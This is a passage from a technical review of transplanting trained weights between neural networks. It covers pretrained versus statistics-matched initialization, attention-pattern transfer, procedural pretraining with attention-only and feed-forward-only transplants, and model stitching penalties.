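| Dataset (images) | DeiT: random | DeiT: statistics | DeiT: weights | ResNet: random | ResNet: statistics | ResNet: weights |
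|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (3,662) | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Mammograms (10,239) | 0.907 | 0.895 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Lymph node tissue (327,680) | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

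In DeiT, using only the mean and variance of each layer's pretrained weights recovered 18% of the gap on retinal photographs and 13% on skin lesions, and did slightly worse than a random start on the other three datasets. Pretrained weights therefore do not help DeiT merely by having a suitable mean and variance in each layer. The same holds for the ResNet on skin lesions, the dataset that most resembles ImageNet. On the two largest datasets, the ResNet had little to gain from any form of pretraining. For lymph node tissue, the whole gap is 0.012, while the scores from a random start had a standard deviation of 0.008.

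Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that *Transfusion* was right about its own setting, a convolutional network with a large dataset unlike ImageNet, and that learned features matter in most others. This does not fully reconcile the two studies. Raghu and colleagues found that statistics recovered 73% of the gap with 10,000 retinal images, whereas Matsoukas and colleagues found 7% for the same kind of network with 3,662. The studies used different photographs, scores and training settings, so neither percentage is a fixed property of the ResNet.

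To see which layers matter, Matsoukas and colleagues gave the first n blocks their trained weights and all later blocks random weights with the trained statistics. This improves on giving the later blocks an ordinary random initialization, because every layer has the trained scale for any n, so any change in the score as n grows must come from the arrangement of the weights. In DeiT, the score jumped when the first few blocks received trained weights and then levelled off. A DeiT cut down to its first five blocks did about as well as the full twelve. In the ResNet, the score rose steadily with n on small datasets and stayed flat on large ones.

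Their explanation is that DeiT's early blocks learn to combine attention to nearby patches with attention to the whole image. A convolutional network such as the ResNet looks at nearby pixels by design, but DeiT has to learn to do so. When DeiT started from statistics alone, it did not learn local attention from the medical images, so it depended on copied layers to provide it.

Which layers carry the benefit of a transplant depends partly on the donor's training data. *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge* (von Rueden, Houben and colleagues, 2022) pretrained networks on clean templates, such as the official symbol for each German traffic sign, before training them on photographs. With 592 photographs, pretraining on varied copies of these templates raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.0%. Ordinary pretraining helped mainly through the early layers, but the benefit of the templates came from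 deeper ones.

### Faster learning without useful features

Neyshabur and colleagues instead kept the pretrained weights intact and made the new images unlike those the donor had seen. They cut each image into square blocks, shuffled the blocks and trained networks on the result, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The blocks ranged from the full image, 224 pixels wide, down to single pixels. In one version they also moved each pixel's red, green and blue values independently. This preserves only the overall distribution of pixel values, so edge and shape detectors are of no use.

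On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretrained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if the advantage came from learned features. On rough sketches it did not shrink. Networks with pretrained weights learned at a fairly steady speed whatever the block size, while those with random weights slowed drastically as the blocks got smaller. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that much of the gain in speed does not come from reusing features, and attribute it to low-level statistics of the data.

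They found the same separation when they fine-tuned from checkpoints saved during pretraining. The gain in training speed began to level off at checkpoint 10, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until checkpoint 60. A hybrid that learns quickly may therefore not have received much knowledge. This matters for *Transfusion* because much of its evidence about individual layers concerns training speed.

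Finding copied features still present after training also proves little. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on chest X-rays from the same pretrained weights, then compared their activations on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The similarity in the first stage of the network was 0.82, compared with less than 0.01 for two networks trained from random weights. Yet Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining brought only mixed gains on chest X-rays. They also found that the first layer of a large ResNet changes little in training even when it starts out random, so a feature can persist simply because training puts little pressure on it to change.

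### What the mean and variance leave out

Trained weights have other regularities that a program can reproduce without training images. In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023), Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter wrote some of these into untrained vision transformers. They made the query matrix correlate with the key matrix, and the value matrix correlate negatively with the output matrix. Accuracy on small image tasks rose by more than 5% in some cases, without pretraining.

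Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, looked for similar patterns in feed-forward blocks. They trained about 10,000 tiny networks and measured which weights tended to vary together. Whole rows or columns of a matrix appeared to share an offset, so they added a small constant to the first matrix of each block in an untrained vision transformer. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the transformer reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 68.4% without the change. The advantage was larger early in training.

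These results limit what the statistics control can show, because drawing every weight independently destroys both the learned features and correlations that help a network train but contain no knowledge of any particular object. The gap between pretrained weights and matched statistics is therefore best read as an upper bound on what learned features contributed. A stricter control would match the correlations as well as the mean and variance.

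### Copying attention patterns alone

In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), Li, Tian and colleagues transferred attention patterns instead of weights. These patterns are the numbers that determine how much each token takes from every other token. They ran a pretrained donor and an untrained recipient side by side on each image. The recipient used the donor's attention patterns and learned everything else from scratch.

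The donor was a large vision transformer that had learned to fill in missing patches of ImageNet pictures. The recipient classified 83.0% of images correctly when trained on ImageNet without the donor, and 85.1% when it used the donor's attention patterns. Fine-tuning the donor gave 85.7%, so the patterns closed 78% of the gap. Li and colleagues also trained the recipient to imitate the patterns, and it then reached 85.7% without needing the donor. Patterns from an untrained donor lowered the score to 72.7%, so the benefit depended on what the donor had learned.

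Li and colleagues conclude that pretrained features are not essential. The recipient developed its own features, which were no more similar to the fine-tuned donor's than those of an independently trained network. But attention patterns are activations, so they still carry the results of the donor's earlier layers, including the feed-forward blocks. Copying the patterns from only the last 15 of 24 layers gave nearly the whole benefit, and the patterns in those layers depend on the most earlier processing. The experiment shows that the patterns are sufficient for this recipient, but not that the knowledge is in the attention weights.

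The patterns were also less useful when the donor had trained on different images. A donor pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, still reached 85.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but copying its patterns gave only 83.1%, closing 5% of the gap.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the test with 20 donors from 11 model families. Seven families helped the recipient. The other four, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2, left it up to 5.1 points worse than training without a donor. Training five times as long did not fix this for the two DINOv2 variants they checked.

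All four families have small components that the standard recipient lacks, such as a learned rescaling of each block's output in DINOv2. Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the recipient with untrained weights. Imitating the patterns of a small DINOv2 had lowered the standard recipient's accuracy by 1.5 points, but it raised the modified recipient's accuracy 10.2 points above that of the same architecture trained alone. Without a donor, the added components lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%. The failed transfers were therefore weak evidence of how much the donors had learned.

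They also copied weights instead of attention patterns, and then trained the whole recipient. With a small DeiT donor, copying the attention weights raised accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%, while copying the feed-forward weights raised it to 77.7%. With DINOv2 as the donor, copying the attention weights lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.7%, while copying the feed-forward weights raised it to 69.2%. So although attention patterns can be nearly sufficient, copying the attention weights helped less than copying the feed-forward weights.

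The contrast grew when the recipient computed attention differently. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) copied weights from standard vision transformers into ones with linear attention, a family of formulas whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Copying DeiT's attention weights changed ImageNet accuracy by +0.2 to −1.2 points relative to a random start, depending on the formula. Where they could be used, Trockman and Kolter's hand-written correlations worked better than the copied weights. Copying the feed-forward blocks, by contrast, brought most of the benefit of pretraining, and training the recipient to match the outputs of the donor's attention modules closed most of the remaining gap. The same query and key matrices produce different attention patterns under a different formula, so those matrices alone did not contain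 what the donor had learned about moving information between patches.

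## Attention and feed-forward layers transplanted into untrained transformers

In the vision experiments above, copying feed-forward weights helped an untrained transformer more than copying attention weights. In small language models, copying attention weights often helps more, though the result depends heavily on the donor's training task. Most of the evidence comes from donors trained without any text.

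### Donors trained on data without meaning

In procedural pretraining, a network trains on sequences that a short program generates before it trains on text, code or another real task. The symbols have no meaning, so the network can learn only the rule that links them. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues used six kinds of procedural data in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025).

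| Data | What the network must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | Close the most recently opened bracket first | ( [ { } ] ) |
| Shuffled brackets | Close every bracket, in any order | ( [ { ] ) } |
| Copying | Repeat the sequence | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 |
| Set | Repeat the sequence without duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 |
| Stack | List what remains after items are added and the newest removed | 1 2 3 remove → 2 1 |
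| Cellular automaton | Compute the next row of zeros and ones from neighbouring cells | – |

Such donors are useful for locating learned knowledge because their training is so narrow. Ordinary text teaches vocabulary, grammar, facts and reasoning all at once, so a layer from a normal language model could help a recipient for many reasons. A donor trained only to copy sequences has one known skill and no facts to transfer. The data also takes very little compute to generate, and the networks can be tiny, so researchers can repeat each experiment many times.

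### Keeping only attention or only feed-forward weights

Shinnick and colleagues divided a donor's weights into three groups: the embeddings E, which represent tokens and positions and turn the final vectors back into token predictions, the attention weights A, and the feed-forward weights F. They then built three kinds of network:

full transplant = (E donor, A donor, F donor)

attention only = (E random, A donor, F random)

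feed-forward only = (E random, A random, F donor)

The researchers trained all the weights of each network on a new task for 10,000 steps, then compared it with a network that had started from random weights. The networks had two layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of only 16 numbers. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In a recall task, the network read 30 marker-value pairs, then saw one of the markers again and had to give its value. In another task, reversed addition, it added two ten-digit numbers written last digit first, so that it could carry digits in reading order.

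| Donor's training data | Recall: full | Recall: attention only | Recall: feed-forward only | Reversed addition: full | Reversed addition: attention only | Reversed addition: feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 71.7 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 | 34.9 | 42.1 | 74.4 |
| Set | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 | 44.6 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 11.6 | 8.7 | 91.1 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
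| None (random start) | 11.3 | – | – | 76.4 | – | – |

With the copying donor, recall accuracy was 18.8% after a full transplant and 99.0% when the recipient received only the attention weights. If the full transplant is used as the donor's score, the recovery score is 87.7/7.5, or 11.7, which makes no sense as a share of a gap. The formula works only if the full transplant performs best, and here the donor's other weights lowered accuracy. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward weights had specialized in the donor's own task.

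Scores varied widely between runs. The full transplant from the stack donor averaged 55.2% with a standard deviation of 39.3 points, so some runs probably came close to solving the recall task while others barely improved. The average therefore partly measures how often a model learns the task within 10,000 steps.

On reversed addition, transplanting only the feed-forward weights worked better than transplanting only the attention weights for five of six donors. This is weak evidence that feed-forward weights help, because none of these hybrids beat the random start's average of 76.4%. The attention weights of the copying, stack and set donors hurt performance, while their feed-forward weights did little or no harm. The random start varied by 23.2 points between runs, so ten runs are too few to distinguish 71% from 76%.

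With donors trained on four types of nested brackets, a full transplant reached 98.3% on recall, but attention alone gave 11.6% and feed-forward weights alone 8.7%. On ordinary addition and sorting, bracket donors also gave a clear benefit only when Shinnick and colleagues transplanted them whole, whereas the set donor's attention weights were enough by themselves. The bracket results resemble the logic-gate case in which an ability needs two modules at once. But the full transplant could also carry over the donor's position embeddings, which both partial transplants randomized. Showing that attention and feed-forward weights are jointly sufficient would require transplanting both without the embeddings.

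### Testing whether the arrangement of the weights matters

As in the vision experiments, a transplant might help only because of the scale of the trained weights. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues damaged the best transplant for each task before training. They either shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the values but destroys their arrangement, or added increasing amounts of random noise. The table shows accuracy in percent after training. The recall column uses the stack donor's attention weights, and the other columns use full transplants from bracket donors.

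| Weights at the start | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Predicting a word in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact transplant | 98.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 41.6 |
| Shuffled | 17.2 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 94.2 | 41.1 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 98.6 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 96.0 | 41.5 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 50.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 32.9 | 56.4 | 83.6 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 40.2 |

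Shuffled weights kept only 7% of the benefit on recall and on addition, so nearly all of the gain on those tasks depended on how the weights were arranged. They kept 72% on sorting and 64% on story text, so most of the gain there did not require the learned arrangement. Results on reversed addition varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

The noise results are harder to interpret. On sorting, the noisiest transplant scored 37.9%, far below the score from a random start, so the noise must have done more than erase what the donor had learned. Adding noise also makes the weights larger, which can slow training or make it unstable. Shuffling is a cleaner control because it doesn't change the scale of the weights.

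Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) extended these experiments in *Procedural Pretraining* with more kinds of data and further controls. In one control, they trained donors on the same sequences with the tokens in random order. Shuffling left the symbol frequencies unchanged, but recall fell to 10.3%, slightly below the result from a random start. The benefit therefore depended on the rule in the data, not on extra training with arbitrary symbols.

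Another control concerned how sharply the attention heads focus. Jiang and colleagues measured this by entropy:

H = − sum over all tokens i of p(i) · log p(i)

A head's entropy measures how widely it spreads its attention across tokens. After training on recall, five of the eight heads in a network that started from the stack donor had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to an even split over roughly two tokens. The other three had an entropy of about 3.0, or roughly 20 tokens. Transplanting only the three heads with the lowest entropy worked as well as transplanting all eight, and sometimes better, while transplanting the three with the highest entropy gave no benefit. Forcing three heads of an untrained network to have equally low entropy did not reproduce the gain, so the gain depended on which tokens the heads attended to.

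This narrows the useful weights to three of the eight heads. However, Jiang and colleagues could identify those heads only after training on the recall task. The heads may have become sharp because the model used them for that task, so the method could not have predicted from the donor alone which heads would matter.

### Hybrids assembled from two donors

A recipient might benefit from taking its attention and feed-forward weights from different donors if each set of weights can carry something useful. Both teams tested this by combining a set donor's attention weights with a cellular-automaton donor's feed-forward weights, then training the hybrid on each of four tasks.

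| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 | 57.4 |
| Set donor, full | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 | 52.6 |
| Set donor, attention only | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 | 80.6 |
| Cellular-automaton donor, full | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Cellular-automaton donor, feed-forward only | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 54.9 |
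| Set attention with cellular-automaton feed-forward | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 | 89.3 |

The combined hybrid averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a random start. Most of the gain came from the set donor's attention weights, which averaged 80.6% alone. Adding the cellular-automaton donor's feed-forward weights raised the average by another 8.7 points, almost entirely by improving reversed addition from 54.4% to 82.9%. Those feed-forward weights did not help on their own, so their benefit depends on the set donor's attention weights.

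Jiang and colleagues take the result as evidence that one can assemble a network from the most useful parts of several donors. Another explanation is that the set donor's attention works badly with random feed-forward weights on reversed addition, and almost any trained feed-forward weights would have fixed this. Shuffling the second donor's feed-forward weights before the transplant, or using weights from a donor that is poor at addition, would distinguish these explanations. The two sets of weights had also never worked together before the transplant, so it was the training afterwards that made them into a working network.

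### Natural language and computer code

Jiang and colleagues then moved to realistic data, using a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. They first trained it on one of three simple procedural tasks (sorting a sequence, removing its duplicates, or merging two sequences without duplicates), then on text, code or mathematics. A few million procedural tokens were enough to help. On C4, a large collection of web text, a model given a full transplant after 2.1 million such tokens needed only 55% of the text to reach the same loss as ordinary training.

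To locate the knowledge, they again kept only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights. Attention alone worked best on Java code without documentation. Feed-forward weights alone worked best on natural language (Wikipedia articles and C4), where they reduced the share of C4 needed from 55% to 42%, and they also scored best on a grammar test. The full transplant was generally best on documented code and math word problems, which mix language with formal structure.

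The benefit for language is surprising if feed-forward blocks store facts, because these donors had no facts to store. Jiang and colleagues leave the reason open. Changing the donor's weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, did not alter the result. They ran their shuffling controls only on the small networks and algorithmic tasks. In the earlier study by Shinnick and colleagues, shuffled weights kept most of the small benefit on story text, so the feed-forward advantage on C4 needs the same control before one can attribute it to learned structure.

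Jiang and colleagues also trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the larger model, a full transplant lowered perplexity on C4 from 28.8 to 27.3 and on documented code from 3.45 to 3.36. The overall benefit therefore extends to 1.3 billion parameters, but the comparison of attention with feed-forward weights comes from the 124-million-parameter model.

### Why cellular automata point to attention instead

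In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about natural language. Their data came from a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights determined how each cell changed at each step, given its neighbours. Each training sequence used its own random network, so the language model had to infer that sequence's rule from the earlier grids.

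They trained models on 164 million tokens of this data, carried over everything except the embeddings and output layer, and then trained on text or code. In a model with 1.6 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 14.66 to 13.82 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and from 1.92 to 1.84 on documented code.

To find the source of the gain, Lee and colleagues reset one group of weights at a time before the second stage. Resetting attention hurt results the most on both web text and code. Keeping the donor's feed-forward and normalization weights made almost no difference on code and worsened results on web text. They infer that attention learns general ways of tracking dependencies, while feed-forward blocks store patterns specific to the automata.

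The difference in design between the two studies can explain their disagreement only through the small normalization weights. Jiang and colleagues kept one component, while Lee and colleagues reset one. These methods can give different answers in general, but a transformer block has only two large components, so resetting attention produces almost the same hybrid as keeping only the feed-forward weights. On web text, this hybrid was the best of the three that Jiang and colleagues compared, yet attention was the most damaging component for Lee and colleagues to reset. An attention reset leaves the donor's normalization weights in place, whereas Jiang and colleagues describe randomizing everything outside the chosen layers.

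The donors' training data is a likelier explanation. A donor that removes duplicates applies the same rule to every sequence and can store that rule in any of its weights. A donor trained on cellular automata has to infer a new rule for each sequence by comparing distant tokens, and only attention moves information between tokens. Shinnick and colleagues showed in small networks that donor data alone can determine whether transplanting attention is enough. With the same recipient and recall task, it was enough when the donor had learned to copy but not when it had learned to match brackets.

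Model size and the amount of training also differed. Lee and colleagues used a model 13 times as large, trained it on about 40 to 80 times as many procedural tokens as the few million that worked well for Jiang and colleagues, and then trained it on more text. One could separate these factors by training both kinds of donor at the same size and for the same number of tokens, then making the same partial transplants from each.

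A third setting, *self-pretraining*, gives some support to the findings on attention. Here a network first trains on the unlabelled inputs of the task it will later learn. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026), keeping only the attention weights from this stage preserved part of the benefit, while keeping only the feed-forward weights preserved little or none. According to the paper, attention-only transplants may underestimate what attention learned, especially in deep networks, because the mismatch between the transplanted attention and the random weights around it can grow from layer to layer.

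### Molecules and the effect of longer donor training

Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chemistry in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*. They used a 12-layer transformer that reads molecules as strings of characters. They first trained each donor on a procedural task: nested brackets, shuffled brackets, reversing a sequence, cellular automata, or the shortest paths between points in a random graph. They then trained the transformer on about 4,000 examples to predict lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

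| Donor's training data | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, shuffled brackets, reversing | As good as the full transplant, or better | Most of the benefit lost |
| Shortest paths | Less than the full transplant | Less than the full transplant |
| Cellular automata | No significant benefit | No significant benefit |

Friedemann and colleagues infer that what the network learns from shortest paths is spread across attention and feed-forward layers. However, their partial transplants also reset the normalization weights, so the trained values of those weights could be part of what was missing.

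In the small networks of Shinnick and colleagues, a donor trained on brackets helped only when transplanted whole, whereas here the attention weights alone were enough. Friedemann and colleagues froze the token embeddings at random values during procedural training and used no learned position embeddings, so the donor could not store anything useful in its embeddings. This fits the earlier suspicion that partial transplants failed in the smaller networks because they left out the position embeddings, although the tasks and architectures also differ in many other ways.

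More procedural training sometimes hurt performance. With 128 types of nested brackets, 6,000 steps of donor training lowered the error on lipophilicity by 9.6% relative to a random start, while 24,000 steps raised it by 13.3%. By then the donor had almost perfectly solved its own task. When Friedemann and colleagues transplanted only the attention weights, the benefit of bracket training persisted at the longest training times, so some of the harm came from the feed-forward or normalization weights.

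This suggests another reason for the disagreement on natural language. Jiang and colleagues trained their feed-forward layers only briefly, so the layers might still be general enough to help, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs for much longer, which might have made them too specialized. But Friedemann and colleagues saw this decline on every kind of data except cellular automata, which their network never fully learned to predict. They also trained each donor only once and repeated only the later stage, so differences between donors could be partly due to chance.

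### Knowledge or a helpful starting point

These experiments mostly identify weights that give a network a helpful starting point for learning. The donors had not been trained on English, Java or molecules, and researchers trained every hybrid on its task before testing it. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues froze any of the transplanted weights, so their scores measure how well a network learns from given starting weights, not what those weights can already do.

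The recall task comes closest to transplanting an actual skill. To solve it, a network must find an earlier copy of the current marker and retrieve the token after it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads, and they would be useful in a donor that copies sequences. Lee and colleagues looked for such heads by feeding repeated random sequences to their trained donors, and found 22 times as many heads attending to the right place as in untrained networks. A donor can thus contain a working mechanism before it is trained on any text. To show that a transplanted mechanism performs the recall task, researchers could freeze the transplanted heads and train only the rest of the network, with frozen random heads as a control.

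For natural language, part of the gain may come from a poor baseline. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the cellular-automaton result and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity with the original random initialization. They then reduced the spread of the initial token embeddings from 1 to 0.02. Both models improved, but the one without procedural training improved more, and the gap closed. When they tuned the initialization for every method, brackets and cellular automata still helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on 1 billion.

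Lee and colleagues had run their own control for initialization. In a 400-million-parameter model, perplexity on web text was 17.83 from a random start and 16.32 after training on cellular automata. Weights with only the donor's basic statistics gave 17.77, which closes 4% of the gap. Trockman and Kolter's hand-written attention correlations gave 17.81. These results show that the donor's weight statistics cannot replace its training, but not whether a better random start would have made that training unnecessary. If so, resetting attention may have hurt partly because the trained attention weights had been compensating for badly scaled embeddings. Repeating the resets with the narrower embeddings would test this.

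Stern and colleagues also found that models lose what they learned from procedural data once they train on text. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text. Stern and colleagues did not test the sequence-merging data that Jiang and colleagues used to improve a model trained on 6.6 billion tokens of C4, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

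The timing of the procedural stage also matters. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026), a 135-million-parameter model that first trained on the stack task scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several linked facts, but was no better at predicting text. The gain was largest when the stack task came before all language training, smaller when it came partway through, and absent when it came afterwards. If the model only needed the stack skill to answer the questions, learning it last should have helped too. But late training may have damaged what the model had learned from text and so hidden a benefit. Still, the advantage of early training lasted through billions of tokens of text, which is consistent with the first stage changing how the model learned from that text.

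The same study also suggests that specific structure matters. Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the oldest item leaves first, removed the benefit. On an artificial task that required following a chain of links, shuffled weights and random weights with the same mean and variance each kept only part of the gain. The benefit of a good starting point can therefore depend on exactly how the weights are arranged, even if they contain none of the knowledge the model later uses.

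An experiment can distinguish stored knowledge from easy relearning by testing knowledge the network could not work out again. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, trained a small transformer to memorize random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each random token takes 11 bits to specify, so the 63 tokens after the first contain 693 bits that the network cannot derive from a rule. They reset one component, retrained the whole network on 10% of the sequences and tested it on the other 90%. If the network could still predict any of those, the information must have survived in the components they had not reset.

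Peng and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers held most of the memorized content, while attention was needed to retrieve it. They found a different division for a skill, searching a graph step by step. The network relearned the search almost perfectly after any reset, but relearning took longest after an attention reset and was quick after a feed-forward reset. Resetting an equal number of randomly chosen feed-forward weights did even less harm, so the number of weights lost does not explain the difference.

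## Joining two networks with a trained connecting layer

Most of the hybrids in the last two sections kept learning after the transplant. In model stitching, researchers freeze the lower layers of a donor A and the upper layers of a recipient B, and train only a small stitching layer between them. They then compare the hybrid's error with B's.

### The stitching penalty

If S is the stitching layer and x an input, the hybrid computes

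hybrid(x) = B_upper( S( A_lower(x) ) )

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty = (lowest error of the hybrid over all allowed S) − (error of B)

If B misclassifies 6% of images and the hybrid 8%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero means that B's upper layers work as well with A's lower layers as with B's own, and a negative penalty means that they work better with A's. Researchers can't try every S, so they train one on the training images and measure the penalty on test images. If training doesn't find the best S, the measured penalty is too high.

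The stitching layer is usually linear. In a transformer it multiplies each token's vector h by one matrix W and adds a constant vector b:

S(h) = h · W + b

In a convolutional network, the connecting layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the features at every position in the image and so can't move information between positions. It can reorder, rotate and rescale features, which is enough to correct the usual mismatch between independently trained networks.

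### Why the stitching layer must be weak

A powerful stitching layer could learn the task itself, and the hybrid would then do well whatever the donor contained. Retraining all of B's upper layers has the same problem. Bansal and colleagues found that, with a 164-layer ResNet, this retraining could fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one. They therefore allow only a linear stitching layer, which can be merged into its neighbour so that the hybrid has the same architecture as the original networks.

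Two experiments tested this choice. In the first, widening the stitching filter from 1 to 9 pixels barely changed the error. In the second, the donor was an untrained network. The penalty was high when many layers came from it, so the stitching layer could not make up for missing knowledge.

However, the penalty was low when only the first few layers came from the untrained network. A low penalty at that depth is no evidence that the donor has learned anything, because random layers also pass on enough of the image for the later layers to use. Resetting early layers often did far more damage, but in those experiments nothing adapted the reset layers' output for the later layers.

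### Donors with different training

The stitching layer comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi. The recipient was always AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with an error of 43%. The donors were trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of pictures of scenes such as kitchens and beaches), or on both. Lenc and Vedaldi trained each stitching layer on ImageNet.

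| Last convolution taken from the donor | ImageNet donor (error, %) | Donor trained on both | Places donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The penalty for the Places donor grows from zero to 22 points, while the penalty for the ImageNet donor stays at 7 or below. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to its task. Yosinski and colleagues reached a similar view by retraining the upper layers, but Lenc and Vedaldi kept those layers fixed, so their result can't depend on how well the layers relearn.

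Bansal and colleagues used the method as a general test of whether good networks learn similar things. They first joined pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization, using several ResNets, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR10. The hybrids performed nearly as well as the original networks at every cut, scoring at most 3 points lower. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

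They then changed how the donors were trained. The recipient was a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet with labels, and the donors were ResNets trained by self-supervision, which learns from unlabelled images, for example by recognising two altered copies of the same picture. Penalties were at most 5 points. In another test the donors learned from poorer labels. Some donors had only the labels "animal" and "object" instead of ten classes, and for others 10%, 50% or all of the labels were random. The first half of each donor's layers still worked about as well in a normal recipient as the recipient's own layers, except when every label was random.

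Layers from a better donor could improve a recipient. Bansal and colleagues trained a recipient on 10,000 images and gave it layers from donors trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. Layers from the 25,000-image donor raised its accuracy. Layers from a wider network also improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. Layers trained for 160 passes through the data improved a network trained for 80.

These results are hard to see with indices that compare activations directly. One popular index, CKA, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same up to rotation and scale). For a self-supervised and a supervised network on CIFAR10, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3 points. If one appended a thousand random numbers to a network's activations, CKA would fall, but a stitching layer could give them zero weight. The penalty reflects only differences that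 affect the recipient's performance on the chosen task.

### Compatibility and location

Bansal and colleagues take a low penalty to mean that B's upper layers can use what A's lower layers provide. This compatibility is only indirect evidence of where either network keeps its knowledge. Suppose a hybrid takes layers 1 to 6 from A and layers 7 to 12 from B, and recognises dogs as well as B does. A's layers may already have identified the dog, or they may pass on little more than fur texture and outlines while B's layers do the recognising. The penalty is zero in both cases, and it doesn't show how much each of A's six layers contributes.

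If a trained and an untrained donor do equally well up to layer 3, but only the trained one still works at layer 6, then the trained donor's first six layers have learned something that B's upper layers need. In the experiment with different amounts of data, the number of images the donor was trained on made little difference when only its first few layers were transplanted, but donors trained on less data did much worse when the networks were joined in the middle. Bansal and colleagues inferred that the middle layers need the most data. To test this, they trained the layers near a network's input and output, about half of the total, on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on all 50,000. The resulting network came within about 2 to 3 points of one trained normally. This shows which layers benefit from additional data, but not what the network learned from it.

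### Fitting the task or fitting the activations

There are two ways to train the stitching layer. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call them task loss matching and direct matching. Task loss matching adjusts W until the hybrid gives the right outputs, which requires running B's frozen upper layers at every step. Direct matching ignores those layers. It runs both networks on the same inputs, collects their activations at the cut in two tables, H_A and H_B, and finds the matrix that best turns one into the other:

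W = the matrix that minimizes ‖H_A · W − H_B‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no labels and no gradual training.

Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods on three convolutional architectures, joining pairs of networks with different random starts. Task loss matching was nearly perfect at most layers of a 20-layer ResNet. Its worst result was after the first convolution, where the hybrid kept 80% of the recipient's accuracy. Direct matching was clearly worse overall. It did fairly well at many layers, but at several the hybrid's accuracy collapsed.

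Least squares penalizes deviations from B's activations whether or not they change B's answer. The effect is clearest when the stitching layer can carry only a few numbers. Suppose B's activations contain one number with a variance of 100 that the upper layers don't use, and one with a variance of 1 that determines the answer. A least-squares layer that can carry only one number will keep the unused one. In a small ten-layer network, Csiszárik and colleagues limited the layer to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions, and task loss matching did better each time.

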